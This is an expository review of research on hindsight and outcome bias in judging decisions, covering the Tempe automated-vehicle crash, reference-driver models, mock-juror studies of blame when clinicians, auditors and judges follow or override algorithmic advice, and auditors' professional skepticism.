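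The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, added a statement calling the crash "predictable and avoidable" and saying that the sequence of events was predictable except for its time and place. As a claim about that particular evening, this is almost pure hindsight bias. It is more reasonable as a claim about the test program, because researchers had known for decades that people are poor at monitoring a machine that almost never fails. A company that relies on one unsupervised person to monitor such a machine should expect that person to miss something eventually.

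### Reference drivers in place of "should have"

The NTSB improvised its attentive-driver benchmark for one crash. Companies that build automated vehicles need a benchmark for thousands of situations, because they want to show that their software responds at least as well as a careful person would. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, a paper by Engström, Liu and colleagues from the automated-vehicle developer Waymo, proposes a general method.

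Engineers have traditionally assumed a fixed response time for drivers, such as 0.75 seconds for an expected event, 1.25 for an unexpected one and 1.5 for a sudden intrusion. Engström and colleagues argue that no such constant exists. In experiments where the car ahead brakes, average response times range from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the conditions of each experiment, chiefly the time gap between the two cars, account for 88% of the variation. Drivers respond faster when the danger is more urgent. An attentive driver in Tempe, with almost four seconds available, might therefore have taken longer than 1.5 seconds to brake.

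It is also often unclear when to start timing a driver's response. Suppose a car on a side road should give way but fails to slow down. The driver on the main road can see it long before anything is wrong. Engström and colleagues start timing at the first surprising evidence, meaning the first observation that conflicts with what a driver would have expected. In this example, that is roughly when the other car could no longer brake comfortably to a stop. Evidence then accumulates until the driver's belief crosses a threshold and she brakes or swerves. In Tempe, a driver who expected the woman to wait in the turning lanes would have been surprised when she walked into the lane beside the SUV's, which is about when the NTSB started timing.

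One measure of a driver's surprise is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability she would have given beforehand to what she then saw. Another car's failure to yield scores 6.6 if she thought it had a 1% chance of happening, and 1 if she thought it had a 50% chance.

Under this definition, the method depends on judging what someone would have expected without knowing the ending, which Fischhoff's students found so hard. In the simpler version, people watch recordings and mark the moment when the evidence became surprising, and they usually know that a conflict is coming. Motavalli and Nestel (2016), in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, a review of research on hindsight bias, report that video replays can increase the bias, probably because the film runs smoothly to the known ending. Marking the moment too early makes the reference driver respond sooner, which holds the automated vehicle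 to a harder standard, while marking it too late makes the standard easier.

*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes computational models of surprise that compare another road user's behavior with what was expected. Waymo told the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International that the expectations come from Multipath, a prediction model its own researchers developed. If the model receives only what was visible up to a given moment, what happened afterward can't influence its expectations. They still depend on the driving it learned from, and Engström and colleagues note that a model trained in San Francisco would differ from one trained in Paris.

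A response time measures when a driver reacts but not what she does next. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2026), Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and Waymo simulate the whole maneuver. Their simulated driver can't perceive closing speeds below a certain threshold, assumes that others will obey the rules until they visibly don't, and makes a new plan once enough surprise has built up. They adjusted the model by hand to match human behavior in two situations, a car braking ahead and an oncoming car cutting across the lane. They report that the same settings also reproduced human responses in a third, a car failing to yield at an intersection. That is a better test than Uber's rerun of the crash its engineers had already studied. But to save computation, they wrote in the relevant traffic rule separately for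 each situation, although they consider a general version feasible. The other vehicle also never reacted to the driver. All three situations involve cars, so the model has not been tested on a pedestrian in the dark.

Waymo has a stake in how good the reference driver is, because it helped build the model and can use it to grade its own vehicles. At 44 mph a car travels about 32 feet in half a second, so a small change in the starting moment can decide whether the reference driver hits someone. On the other hand, Engström and colleagues suggest fitting the model to unimpaired drivers with their eyes on the conflict, which is a higher standard than average driving and one that the Tempe operator failed to meet. Their assumptions are also in writing, so a regulator who distrusts them can change the starting moment and run the comparison again, which isn't possible when a reviewer simply says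 that a driver should have seen it coming. Replaying crashes also leaves out the uneventful drives on which the same software might have braked hard for nothing, and Uber gave such false alarms as the reason for its one-second hold.

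## How reviewers judge a decision when an algorithm advised or decided

Investigators in Tempe could read in the log how the software had classified the woman with the bicycle at each moment. A reviewer with such a record still has to decide how far the software's output excuses a person who relied on it, or counts against one who did not. At the screening clinic, the score was low and the radiologist agreed with it. If the score had been high and she had still sent the all-clear, that would have been an override, a person's decision to go against an algorithm's recommendation. Most experiments on this subject ask people to act as jurors in cases where someone was harmed, and vary what the algorithm advised and how the defendant responded.

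### Following and overriding a decision aid

Accounting researchers took up the question early, because auditors use decision aids and investors sue auditors when an audit fails. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave actual jurors a hypothetical lawsuit over an audit failure. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who had overridden it more responsible than one who had used no aid. They held an auditor who had followed it less responsible, even though the aid turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, the aid made almost no difference to their judgments.

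These jurors reasoned much as a fair reviewer should. An auditor has good reason to follow a reliable aid and little reason to follow an unreliable one, whether or not the aid turns out to be right in a particular case.

Judges were less forgiving in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures* (1995), in which Anderson, Jennings and colleagues asked American trial judges to assess a similar case. The judges found more liability when the auditor had not made full use of the aid than when there was no aid, but full use did not lower liability when the aid failed to pick out the error in the accounts.

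Medical experiments from the same period had mixed results on whether people penalize physicians for overriding an aid. In the second of two experiments in *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006), 166 medical students and 154 undergraduates judged cases in which a diagnosis had gone wrong. They blamed physicians who agreed with a computer aid, or gave up their own opinion to follow it, less than physicians without one, and blamed those who defied it about as much as physicians without one. This is the opposite of how the judges had treated auditors. Medical students were less harsh than undergraduates and accurately predicted the undergraduates' answers.

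In a study closer to a trial, Hal Arkes and two colleagues sent a DVD of a malpractice case to 1,000 Americans eligible for jury service, and 655 returned usable answers. The case concerned possible appendicitis, and the decision aid was the Alvarado score, which adds up points for a patient's symptoms. All eight versions of the case ended in the same harm. The 2006 conference version of the study, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, reported that jurors were more likely to find against a physician who defied a high score. The published article, *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2008), instead reports that using the aid had no influence on the verdict. Both report that jurors who found the physician liable wanted a harsher punishment if he had defied the aid.

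The aid mattered little to the verdict, probably because its score only adds up symptoms the jurors had already heard about, so they learned almost nothing from it. They sided with physicians who operated on patients with many symptoms and didn't operate on patients with few. Jurors can't read a brain scan themselves, so software that reads one for them can have much more influence.

### Radiologists who missed what the software found

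Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults to decide a suit against a radiologist. In one case he had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. In the other he had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment and led to the patient's death. Some participants read nothing about AI. The rest read that an AI had either found what he missed or missed it too, and some of them also learned how often the AI was wrong. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

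| What the jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | About a third |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, and jurors learned that half of its alarms are false | 48.8% |

When the radiologist rejected the AI's flag, the share of people siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than in the version without AI. Agreeing with the software did not clearly protect him. Each condition had at most about 270 people, so the differences between 56.3%, 50.0% and 48.8% could all be due to chance. In the chest case, the flag and the error rates affected the verdicts less.

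Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and his results fit that. Jurors punished the override heavily when they knew nothing of the error rate, but not when they knew that half of the alarms were false. In Lowe and colleagues' terms, people seem to assume that a system is highly reliable when they learn nothing about its reliability.

The same group then varied how the radiologist had used the software, in an experiment published in *Nature Health* and described in the managed-care journal article *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (AJMC, 2026). All 282 participants read that the AI had flagged the scan and that the radiologist had found no bleed. In one version, he read the scan once, already knowing about the flag. In the other, he read it first without the AI and then again with the flag, and found no bleed either time.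 Of the participants given the single-read version, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) given the double-read version. The difference is 22 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 11 to 33.

According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researchers did not look into why the workflow affected jurors' judgments. Jurors may have given the radiologist who read the scan twice credit for the extra work, which is reasonable up to a point. But his extra reading came before he knew about the AI's flag. Once they knew about it, both radiologists looked once and rejected a correct warning. Jurors could also have held the double reading against him, since he missed the bleed twice. They may simply have taken a more elaborate procedure as a sign of care.

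A practice that adopts double reading for this reason spends more time on reading, as Bernstein pointed out in an AJMC interview, *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). The mock trial could not show whether double reading also makes the radiologist more accurate.

### What a flag is evidence of

Every juror in these experiments knew that someone had come to harm, so the experiments measure how advice changes blame after harm. They don't measure outcome bias, because no juror judged the same override without knowing the result or after a good result. The 17-point shift against the radiologist when there was a flag could be a fair response to an ignored warning, hindsight about a warning that happened to be right, or both.

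To see how much a flag should count, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients scanned for a suspected stroke have a bleed. The software flags 90 of the patients with a bleed and 90 of the 900 without one. The share of its alarms that are wrong, called the false discovery rate, is 90 in 180, or 50%, as in the experiment. The share of its all-clears that are wrong, called the false omission rate, is 10 in 820, or about 1.2%.

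In this example, a flag raises the chance of a bleed from 10% to 50% before the radiologist has looked at the scan. That is a strong reason to look hard, especially when the next step is a drug that makes bleeding worse. The flag was on the screen at the time, so a reviewer may fairly ask what the radiologist did about it. If a careful radiologist overlooks 10% of the flagged bleeds and never reports one on a clean scan, he will find nothing on 9 of the flagged scans with a bleed and on all 90 without one. Of these 99 overrides, 90 are right, but each still carries a 9% chance of a bleed. The quality of the override depends on whether that risk was low enough to go ahead with the drug, and a juror who hears only that the AI found the bleed can't judge that.

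This juror is likely to assume the radiologist knew the flag was right, though on the day it looked the same as the 90 false ones. Disclosing the false discovery rate corrects this mistake but may lead to the opposite one. Jurors who learned that half of the alarms were false treated the radiologist no worse than if there had been no alarm, as though a warning that is right half the time were worth nothing. When the software had also missed the bleed, fewer jurors faulted the radiologist once they knew how rarely its all-clear was wrong. Disclosure had the right effect here, because an all-clear that is almost always right is a good reason for a radiologist to feel reassured.

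*Radiologist burnout* (2026), a review of AI's effects on the profession, notes that some institutions also keep permanent records of the AI's findings with the images. These records are useful for a fair review as long as they also show the flagging threshold and the error rates of the version in use, because a mark on its own seems to point to the right answer.

An AI reading made only after the harm is much weaker evidence. Suppose the woman's lawyer runs the old mammogram through current software and it marks the spot where the cancer later appeared. The radiologist never saw that mark, so she can't have ignored it. The mark is some evidence that the image held a visible trace, though software can respond to patterns that people don't see. The lawyer can also try other programs until one flags the image. If five programs each flag 10% of images with nothing to find, and their errors are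 independent, the chance that at least one flags such an image is 41%.

Even so, such a reading could persuade a court. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to convince jurors that a radiologist should be excused for missing something once they can see it for themselves. Berlin was writing before AI, about experts who point at the film. A program that circles the tumour also shows jurors what was missed, and they may be more likely to forget that the program, like the expert, is being used after the fact.

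### Advice about treatment

Later results show whether a flag on a scan was correct. Advice about treatment may also conflict with what most physicians do, and legal scholars had worried that juries would punish physicians for following unusual advice from a computer. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with a scenario in which a woman has ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg), and the physician accepts or rejects the recommendation. The treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

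In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with data from 2023 and 2024. They added German participants, including physicians, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Raters | Standard dose, as the AI advised | Standard dose, against the AI | Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | Nonstandard dose, against the AI |
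|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | About 6.1 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 study, following the AI's recommendation raised the rated reasonableness of the physician's decision by 1.22 points, whichever dose he gave. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended that dose. The AI's recommendation therefore had nearly twice the effect of standard practice, and a nonstandard dose that the AI recommended was rated more reasonable than a standard dose that it did not.

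Tacconelli and colleagues regard the American part of their study as a successful replication. The four ratings did stay in the same order, but the value of the AI's support fell from 1.22 points to 0.42. They also call accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice equivalent because the difference was smaller than half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). This test is loose, because the gap they emphasize, between accepting and rejecting standard advice, was only about 0.44 of a standard deviation among the Americans.

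The German physicians are the raters who most resemble professional reviewers. They were more lenient than the public, and they rated following the AI at about 6 out of 7 whether its advice was standard or not. The lowest rating, 5.31, was still favorable and went to the physician who gave the unusual dose against the AI's advice. Only about 60 physicians rated each version, and all worked in university hospitals.

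Like the radiology studies, these studies examine liability only when harm has occurred, a limit Tobia and colleagues acknowledge. Because the treatment always fails, a physician who follows the AI has always followed bad advice. Tobia and colleagues treat a physician who rejects the AI's advice as having always rejected good advice, although the failure of one dose doesn't strictly show that a dose five times as large would have been safe. People may therefore have penalized any rejection of the AI, or only rejection when it was right. None of the four versions includes a physician who rejects bad advice and saves the patient.

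### Judges with risk scores, and audits by software

Advice from an algorithm did not change blame in any consistent way when the decision maker was a judge. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, described a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while driving drunk. In some versions, the judge had either followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation or rejected its recommendation of prison. In others, the advice came from a probation officer or from both the officer and an algorithm, or the judge had no advice.

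In the first two samples, people blamed a judge slightly more for agreeing with the algorithm (by about 9% of the scale) or overriding it (about 6%) than for deciding alone. The difference between agreeing and overriding was not significant, and advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. In a third sample of 1,423 people, neither agreeing nor overriding had a significant effect on blame. Legal scholars had predicted that agreeing would shield the judge from blame and that overriding would expose him to it.

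Averages may hide opposite reactions. When the judge overrode the algorithm, people who trusted experts most blamed him about 33% more than those who trusted them least. When he agreed with it, many thought he should have relied more on his own judgment. This view seemed to account for about two thirds of the extra blame, though Ozer and colleagues warn that the finding is fragile.

People may have judged the radiologist's override more harshly partly because a radiologist who rejects a correct flag has missed something in the image, while a judge who releases a defendant despite a recommendation of prison has only disagreed with a forecast. The public also expects the judge to weigh that forecast against other things, such as the harm that prison does. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment has compared the two kinds of decision directly.

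Results from auditing are mixed too, partly because the software does different jobs. In *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence*, Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) studied audits in which software flags many suspicious transactions and someone must choose which to follow up. Jurors found more negligence when an AI chose than when the audit team did, and most when no professional standard covered the use of such tools. They also thought the failure was more foreseeable when the AI had chosen. The facts of the failure don't explain this difference, so using an AI seems to have made the failure look more predictable.

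In *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion*, 800 people eligible for jury service judged auditors who had either tested a sample of a company's transactions or used software to check all of them. The method had no direct effect on findings of negligence. Participants viewed sampling less favorably than software only when the auditors had also concluded that the company's internal controls were effective. The software replaced a weaker test without replacing anyone's judgment, which is probably why participants did not hold it against the auditors.

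In *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2021) found that failing to consult an available aid did not lower ratings of a physician's competence after either a good or a bad result. In a second experiment, which used only bad results, participants learned that the aid was more accurate than the physician, but still rated him no lower than a physician with no aid. They gave low ratings to a physician who consulted the aid and ignored it, so after a bad result a physician looked worse for checking the aid and disagreeing than for never checking, although checking is more careful.

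### Decisions handed to a machine

When a person hands the whole decision to an algorithm, reviewers have to judge both the choice to delegate and what the algorithm then did. *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring outcome bias in this situation. One participant, the principal, entrusted a risky investment to another, the agent, who could decide personally or use an algorithm. The principal then rewarded or penalized the agent, and only some principals knew how the investment had turned out when they did so. The mock trials lack this comparison.

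The principals based rewards and penalties heavily on results, whether the agent had decided or had left it to the algorithm, so delegating doesn't keep a person from being judged by luck. They didn't give agents who delegated less credit for a gain or less blame for a loss, though they could reasonably have done so, since an agent who hands a decision to a fixed procedure has even less to do with the result than one who picks the investment.

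Other research suggests that people judge humans and machines more differently than this. César Hidalgo and his co-authors have claimed that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, outcome bias should be worse for automated decisions than for human ones. *Do Intentions Influence Judgments in Human–AI Decision-Making?* (Merz and Terrucha, 2026) tested this claim with a "trembling hand" game, in which chance can turn a decision maker's fair choice into an unfair division of money, or the reverse. Participants could punish the decision maker, which was either a person or an AI.

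Their preliminary results show that people punished mainly according to the outcome. Intentions had only a marginal effect, and only for human decision makers. When the outcome was unintended, punishment did not differ significantly between human and AI decision makers. These results give some support to Hidalgo's claim that people judge machines by outcomes, but very little to his claim that they judge humans by intentions.

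Delegating a decision can also count against a person before the result is known. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) describes a lending game in which borrowers repaid less often when the lender had delegated the decision to lend, and less often still when the lender had delegated it to an algorithm. Borrowers attributed this to the lender's lack of effort and involvement. Reviewers may react the same way to a clinic whose software sends all-clears without a radiologist's decision. They would then hold a missed cancer against the clinic both as a bad result and as a sign that nobody had bothered to look. The second complaint may be justified, but it applies from the day the clinic installs the software, even if no cancer is ever missed.

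### Dividing the blame between person and machine

When software and a person both contribute to harm, reviewers have to divide the blame, as the NTSB did in Tempe. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2019) presents a study of this using hypothetical crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian while a main driver and a backup driver, each a human or a machine, share control. About 5,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*.

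If only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. If both did, people blamed the machine less. In the Tempe crash, the software failed to recognize that someone was crossing and the operator was looking down, so this finding would predict that the public blames the software less. Awad and colleagues worry that if the public blames the person behind the wheel, companies will face less pressure to fix the faults.

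The finding does not hold everywhere. The Society for Risk Analysis's *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* reports a later study of partly automated cars, in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human driver. The two results are compatible if people rely on default assumptions about the machine when they aren't told who made which mistake, but no study has tested that directly. *From Assistance to Autonomy* (2026) summarizes surveys on AI-assisted medical care in which the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm, while physicians more often hold developers and institutions responsible.

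In an experiment reported in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people divided blame for a collision with a pedestrian among the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, its manufacturer and the government. For fully automated vehicles, they blamed the user little and the manufacturer and government heavily. The severity of the crash did not change how blame varied with the type of vehicle, although people blamed the government more when the crash was severe. The anesthesiologists who reviewed claims, by contrast, were much harsher when the injury was permanent. Both crashes in the vehicle study were bad results, so it can't show how a reviewer would have judged the same car if there had been no collision.

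The Chinese-language study *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属* found that people in China and South Korea held the occupants of a fully automated car more responsible for an accident than they would hold a taxi's passengers, although the occupants had no more control over the driving. People expected the occupants to have foreseen the possible consequences of using a driverless car. Hindsight bias could affect this expectation, because a rider's decision to order a driverless taxi may look riskier after a crash than it did before.

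### The experiment that is missing

The mock trials show that advice on file changes how people assign blame after harm, and that jurors respond sensibly to a system's reliability when they know it. They do not show whether an algorithm makes reviewers more or less prone to outcome bias. Pezzo and Pezzo's first study bears on that question. In it, 59 undergraduates read about a physician who had made a correct or an incorrect diagnosis, with or without a decision aid. With the aid, they rated the correct diagnosis less favorably and the incorrect one less unfavorably. The aid thus narrowed the gap between ratings of good and bad results, which is reasonable if the computer was partly responsible for the result. But the study is weak evidence, because it had only about 15 people in each group and no physician who went against the aid.

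A better experiment would vary the result, the advice and whether the person followed it, and would include a group that isn't told the result. Two invented examples show why that group matters. In both, 56% of jurors who learn that there was a bleed fault a radiologist who worked without AI and reported none, and 73% fault one who overrode an AI flag, which is almost exactly what Bernstein and colleagues observed. In the first example, the figures among jurors who don't know the result are 40% and 57%, so overriding the flag adds 17 points whether or not jurors know the result, and learning of the bleed adds 16 points with or without a flag. In the second, both figures are 40% among jurors who don't know the result, so the whole 17-point difference comes from learning that the flag was right.

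The second account would not be pure bias either. Bleeds that software can find are probably easier for people to find too, so missing a flagged bleed may be stronger evidence of carelessness than missing one the software also missed. Researchers would therefore need to tell participants how often careful and careless radiologists miss each kind of bleed.

A new study could take most of its design from existing ones. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) let participants reward or punish another person for doing a task personally or delegating it. Participants set one amount for success and another for failure before they knew which had happened. This is efficient because every participant judges every case. But people who see the good and the bad result side by side may give matching answers to be consistent, as Baron and Hershey's students did, so each person in the new study should judge only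 one case.

The experiment would therefore need about 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect as big as 17 points, and almost 1,100 in each group for an effect half that size. The participants should include people who review decisions for a living. The closest samples so far are the 248 German physicians and the American judges in the 1995 study.

The body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to an opinion article of September 2026 cited in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). These claims will come with logs, experts and money at stake, but they can't replace the experiment because they will tend to leave out decisions that turned out well. In the stroke example, the careful radiologist was right in 90 of his 99 overrides, and those 90 patients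 have no missed bleed to sue over.

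## How expecting to be judged by results changes decisions

Doctors, auditors and pilots know that someone may review their decisions later, and they can guess how a reviewer will react to a bad result. If they expect to be judged by results, they have a reason to choose whatever will look best afterwards, even when the evidence they have favors something else. Outcome bias would then change even decisions that nobody reviews. The best evidence on this effect comes from auditing, where the first reviewer is usually the auditor's supervisor.

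### The check that finds nothing

Suppose a client reports that its sales grew by 9% while it lost customers and staff. The accounts may contain a misstatement, meaning an error or a fraud, or there may be an innocent explanation. The auditor can find out only by spending extra hours and irritating the client. Auditors call the willingness to investigate in such cases professional skepticism, and most of the time the investigation finds no misstatement. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, by Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer, cites a study of 160 samples from 51 audits in which nearly 60% of the samples contained no misstatement. About a quarter of the auditors in the paper's own experiment had never found a misstatement large enough to matter.

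A check can be justified even if it finds nothing. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) kept a junior auditor's reasoning and actions the same and varied only whether the investigation uncovered a misstatement. Supervisors rated the junior lower when it did not. Juniors who had consulted a superior along the way got better ratings overall, but consulting did not remove the effect of the result. Auditors in the field also expected their superiors to judge them this way.

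Schaefer and Brazel, in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I*, add that the effect persisted even when the evaluators themselves had approved the extra work beforehand. This makes the effect hard to defend as a fair use of evidence. A fruitless check might suggest that a junior is bad at picking which oddities to pursue, but a supervisor who approved the check had thought it worth pursuing too. The extra hours don't explain the effect either, since supervisors tend to accept them as a normal cost of the audit when a check finds something.

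Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found the same effect in three further studies. Recording in the audit's budget file that the overrun came from justified skepticism did not reduce the effect.

It is less clear how the effect bears on a junior auditor's decision whether to check. Supervisors could rate auditors higher after a find than after no find because they reward the find, penalize finding nothing, or both. Marshall, Mullis and colleagues ran two experiments with practicing auditors that separated the effects of the decision to check, its result and the budget overrun. Supervisors rewarded auditors who found a misstatement but did not penalize those who found nothing, even when they went over budget.

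Auditors' incentive to check depends heavily on whether fruitless checks lower their ratings. Suppose that one justified check in ten finds a misstatement, which earns the auditor two rating points. If each fruitless check loses one point, ten checks gain two points and lose nine, and an auditor who cares about ratings will stop checking. If fruitless checks lose nothing, the same ten checks gain two points, and the outcome effect encourages checking. But Brazel and colleagues found that auditors expect the result to count, so they could be discouraged from checking even in a firm that doesn't penalize fruitless checks.

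Supervisors in at least one other field, professional football, do impose real penalties for bad outcomes. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors' Evaluations Overweight Subordinates' Performance Outcomes?*, compared coaches' ratings of players after narrow wins and narrow losses, when the players had presumably performed about equally well. Coaches cut the ratings sharply after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. The bias was stronger when the ratings drew on less complete measures of performance, which is worrying for auditing because skepticism is hard to measure.

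### Rewards for justified checks

If auditors avoid extra checks because they expect no credit, a firm could try giving them credit. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer tested this with 112 audit seniors from an international firm, with almost three years of experience on average. The seniors read a scenario in which they had done a justified extra check on a client's depreciation, which had found nothing, gone over budget and annoyed the client. Half learned that their manager had rated this work "exceeded expectations". The others got "met expectations", which auditors do not see as a reward.

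They then examined the sales of one of the client's divisions. Reported sales grew by 9% in every version, while figures such as the number of customers and employees fell by 1%, 21% or 41%, depending on the version. The table shows how many of the 110 seniors in the final sample asked for more work on the sales figures, and how many listed the mismatch as a point to raise with their manager.

| Fall in customers, employees and similar figures | Asked for more work: not rewarded / rewarded | Would tell the manager: not rewarded / rewarded |
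|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35% / 45% | 31% / 44% |
| 21% | 50% / 53% | 36% / 50% |
| 41% | 70% / 44% | 79% / 53% |

Seniors without a reward asked for more work as the warning sign got worse, but rewarded seniors didn't. The rewarded seniors had noticed the problem, since they rated the worst mismatch 7.2 out of 10, close to the others' 7.9. They also expected their manager to rate their next piece of work lower than they thought it deserved. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer conclude that the seniors saw the reward as luck and chose not to risk what they had gained.

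The evidence that the reward did harm is weaker than this account suggests, and the experiment better supports the conclusion that a single reward doesn't help. Across all three versions, 53% of the unrewarded seniors and 47% of the rewarded ones asked for more work, a negligible difference in a sample of this size. The 26-point gap in the worst case involves only 38 people, and a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.11. The claim that the reward backfired relies mostly on a statistical model that splits the small overall effect into a negative effect, through the seniors' sense that such a rating would lift them above their peers, and a positive effect of nearly the same size.

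Two more experiments in the 2021 published version suggest that auditors learn this reaction at work. According to NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors*, 36 professional auditors reacted like those in the first experiment, but 52 graduate students in accounting followed up *more* often after a reward. In the last experiment, half of 71 students learned that their supervisor consistently supported justified checking, and their follow-up increased more than that of the other half. Students haven't had supervisors who mark them down, and the same promise has not been shown to work on people who have.

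Supervisors, like their juniors, are rated by someone. Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer gave 127 auditors, nearly all of whom had evaluated subordinates, a case in which a junior investigated a mismatch and found that the client had moved some work overseas. They rated the junior more favorably if they thought the partner above them would approve, or if they had often consulted their own superiors when investigating something. Even so, they put the junior at about 1 on a scale from 0 (appropriately skeptical) to 5 (overly skeptical). They all knew that the check had found nothing wrong, so the survey can't show whether they would have thought it excessive before knowing the result.

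Ordinary audit firm practice may reinforce the problem. Firms train auditors in skepticism with cases that contain misstatements. When a check in a real audit finds a misstatement, auditors record it in the file of adjustments, but a check that finds nothing may leave no record that anyone will see.

### Judges and jurors in audit cases

Supervisors may object to checks that found nothing, but the prospect of going to court encourages auditors to check more, because a court hears about the check that nobody made before a client collapsed. Lowe and Reckers (2006), in *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges and jurors' evaluations*, reviewed the experiments on such cases and called the outcome effects robust. In one 1993 experiment, 65 American judges and 58 auditors from the largest firms assessed an auditor's decision, and knowing the result affected both groups' assessments. The judges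 were also harsher overall.

Duh and Lin (2010) summarize that experiment, among others, in *Outcome Knowledge, Experience, and Judges' Evaluation of Audit Quality*, and report their own with judges in Taiwan. Taiwanese judges decide these cases without a jury, and a newly trained judge may hear one alone. The 42 judges in the experiment read about a maker of electronic toys whose largest customer was short of cash, whose union was threatening to strike and whose main market was considering stricter safety rules. The case also included good signs, such as a fast-growing industry and satisfied suppliers. The auditors had weighed all this and signed a clean opinion. Half of the judges also learned that all three dangers had materialized, that the company had gone bankrupt and that investors were suing the auditors.

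Judges who didn't know about the bankruptcy rated the audit 3.74 on average on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 7 (very good), while judges who knew rated it 2.91. The difference is significant on one standard test (p = 0.044) but not on another that makes fewer assumptions (p = 0.082). The difference may also partly reflect the lawsuit, because the judges who learned of the bankruptcy also read the investors' accusations.

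Duh and Lin then divided the judges at the median experience of about eight and a half years.

| Judges | Bankruptcy not known | Bankruptcy known |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 4.36 | 2.90 |
| More experienced | 3.05 | 2.91 |

News of the bankruptcy barely affected the more experienced judges' ratings, and Duh and Lin conclude that experience reduces hindsight bias. With only 10 or 11 judges in each cell, the pattern could easily be weaker than it looks. Even if it holds, the judges' experience would do little to help an auditor, because both groups gave the same rating once they knew about the bankruptcy. The experienced judges were harsh even without the news. They may have learned to judge an audit by its reasoning alone and found this one poor, or they may have seen so many failed companies in court that they assumed this one had failed too.

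Whether expecting such a review makes auditors more careful depends on what they think the reviewer will look at. Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey by Westermann and others in which auditors said that regulators' inspections and internal reviews of their working papers made them more skeptical, while time budgets and excessive documentation made them less so. The survey relied on the auditors' own accounts rather than on observations of their work.

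### Reviewing an algorithm's output

A radiologist whose software flags an image is in much the same position as an auditor who notices that sales and customer numbers don't match. If she recalls 1,000 women whose chance of cancer is exactly at the screening clinic's threshold of 30 in 1,000, about 970 will turn out to be healthy, even though every recall was right. A manager who rated her by her false alarms would penalize her for following the clinic's own rule, and she might start to dismiss flags she ought to pursue. This is conjecture, since the experiments on skepticism tested auditors.

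*Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions* (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues, 2020) reports that practicing auditors using software to find red flags in a client's accounts were less skeptical about the flags when more of them were false positives. Consistently rewarding skepticism made the auditors more skeptical, but not when the false positive rate was high. They may have feared a bad rating, but it also makes sense to spend less time on each flag when most are false, because each is weaker evidence. The limited effect of rewards suggests that the auditors were partly responding to the quality of the flags.

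NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) reports that auditors were less likely to follow up on red flags from tests they had not helped to develop. Most radiologists also use software that someone else built.

People might also avoid asking for help if it could count against them. NC State's *Study* (2026) describes research in which managers questioned the solo work of senior auditors who had a history of consulting technology specialists. Physicians have a similar reason not to consult a computer aid if they expect the low ratings that Pezzo, Nash and colleagues found for consulting an aid and then ignoring it, though nobody in those experiments had to choose whether to consult one.

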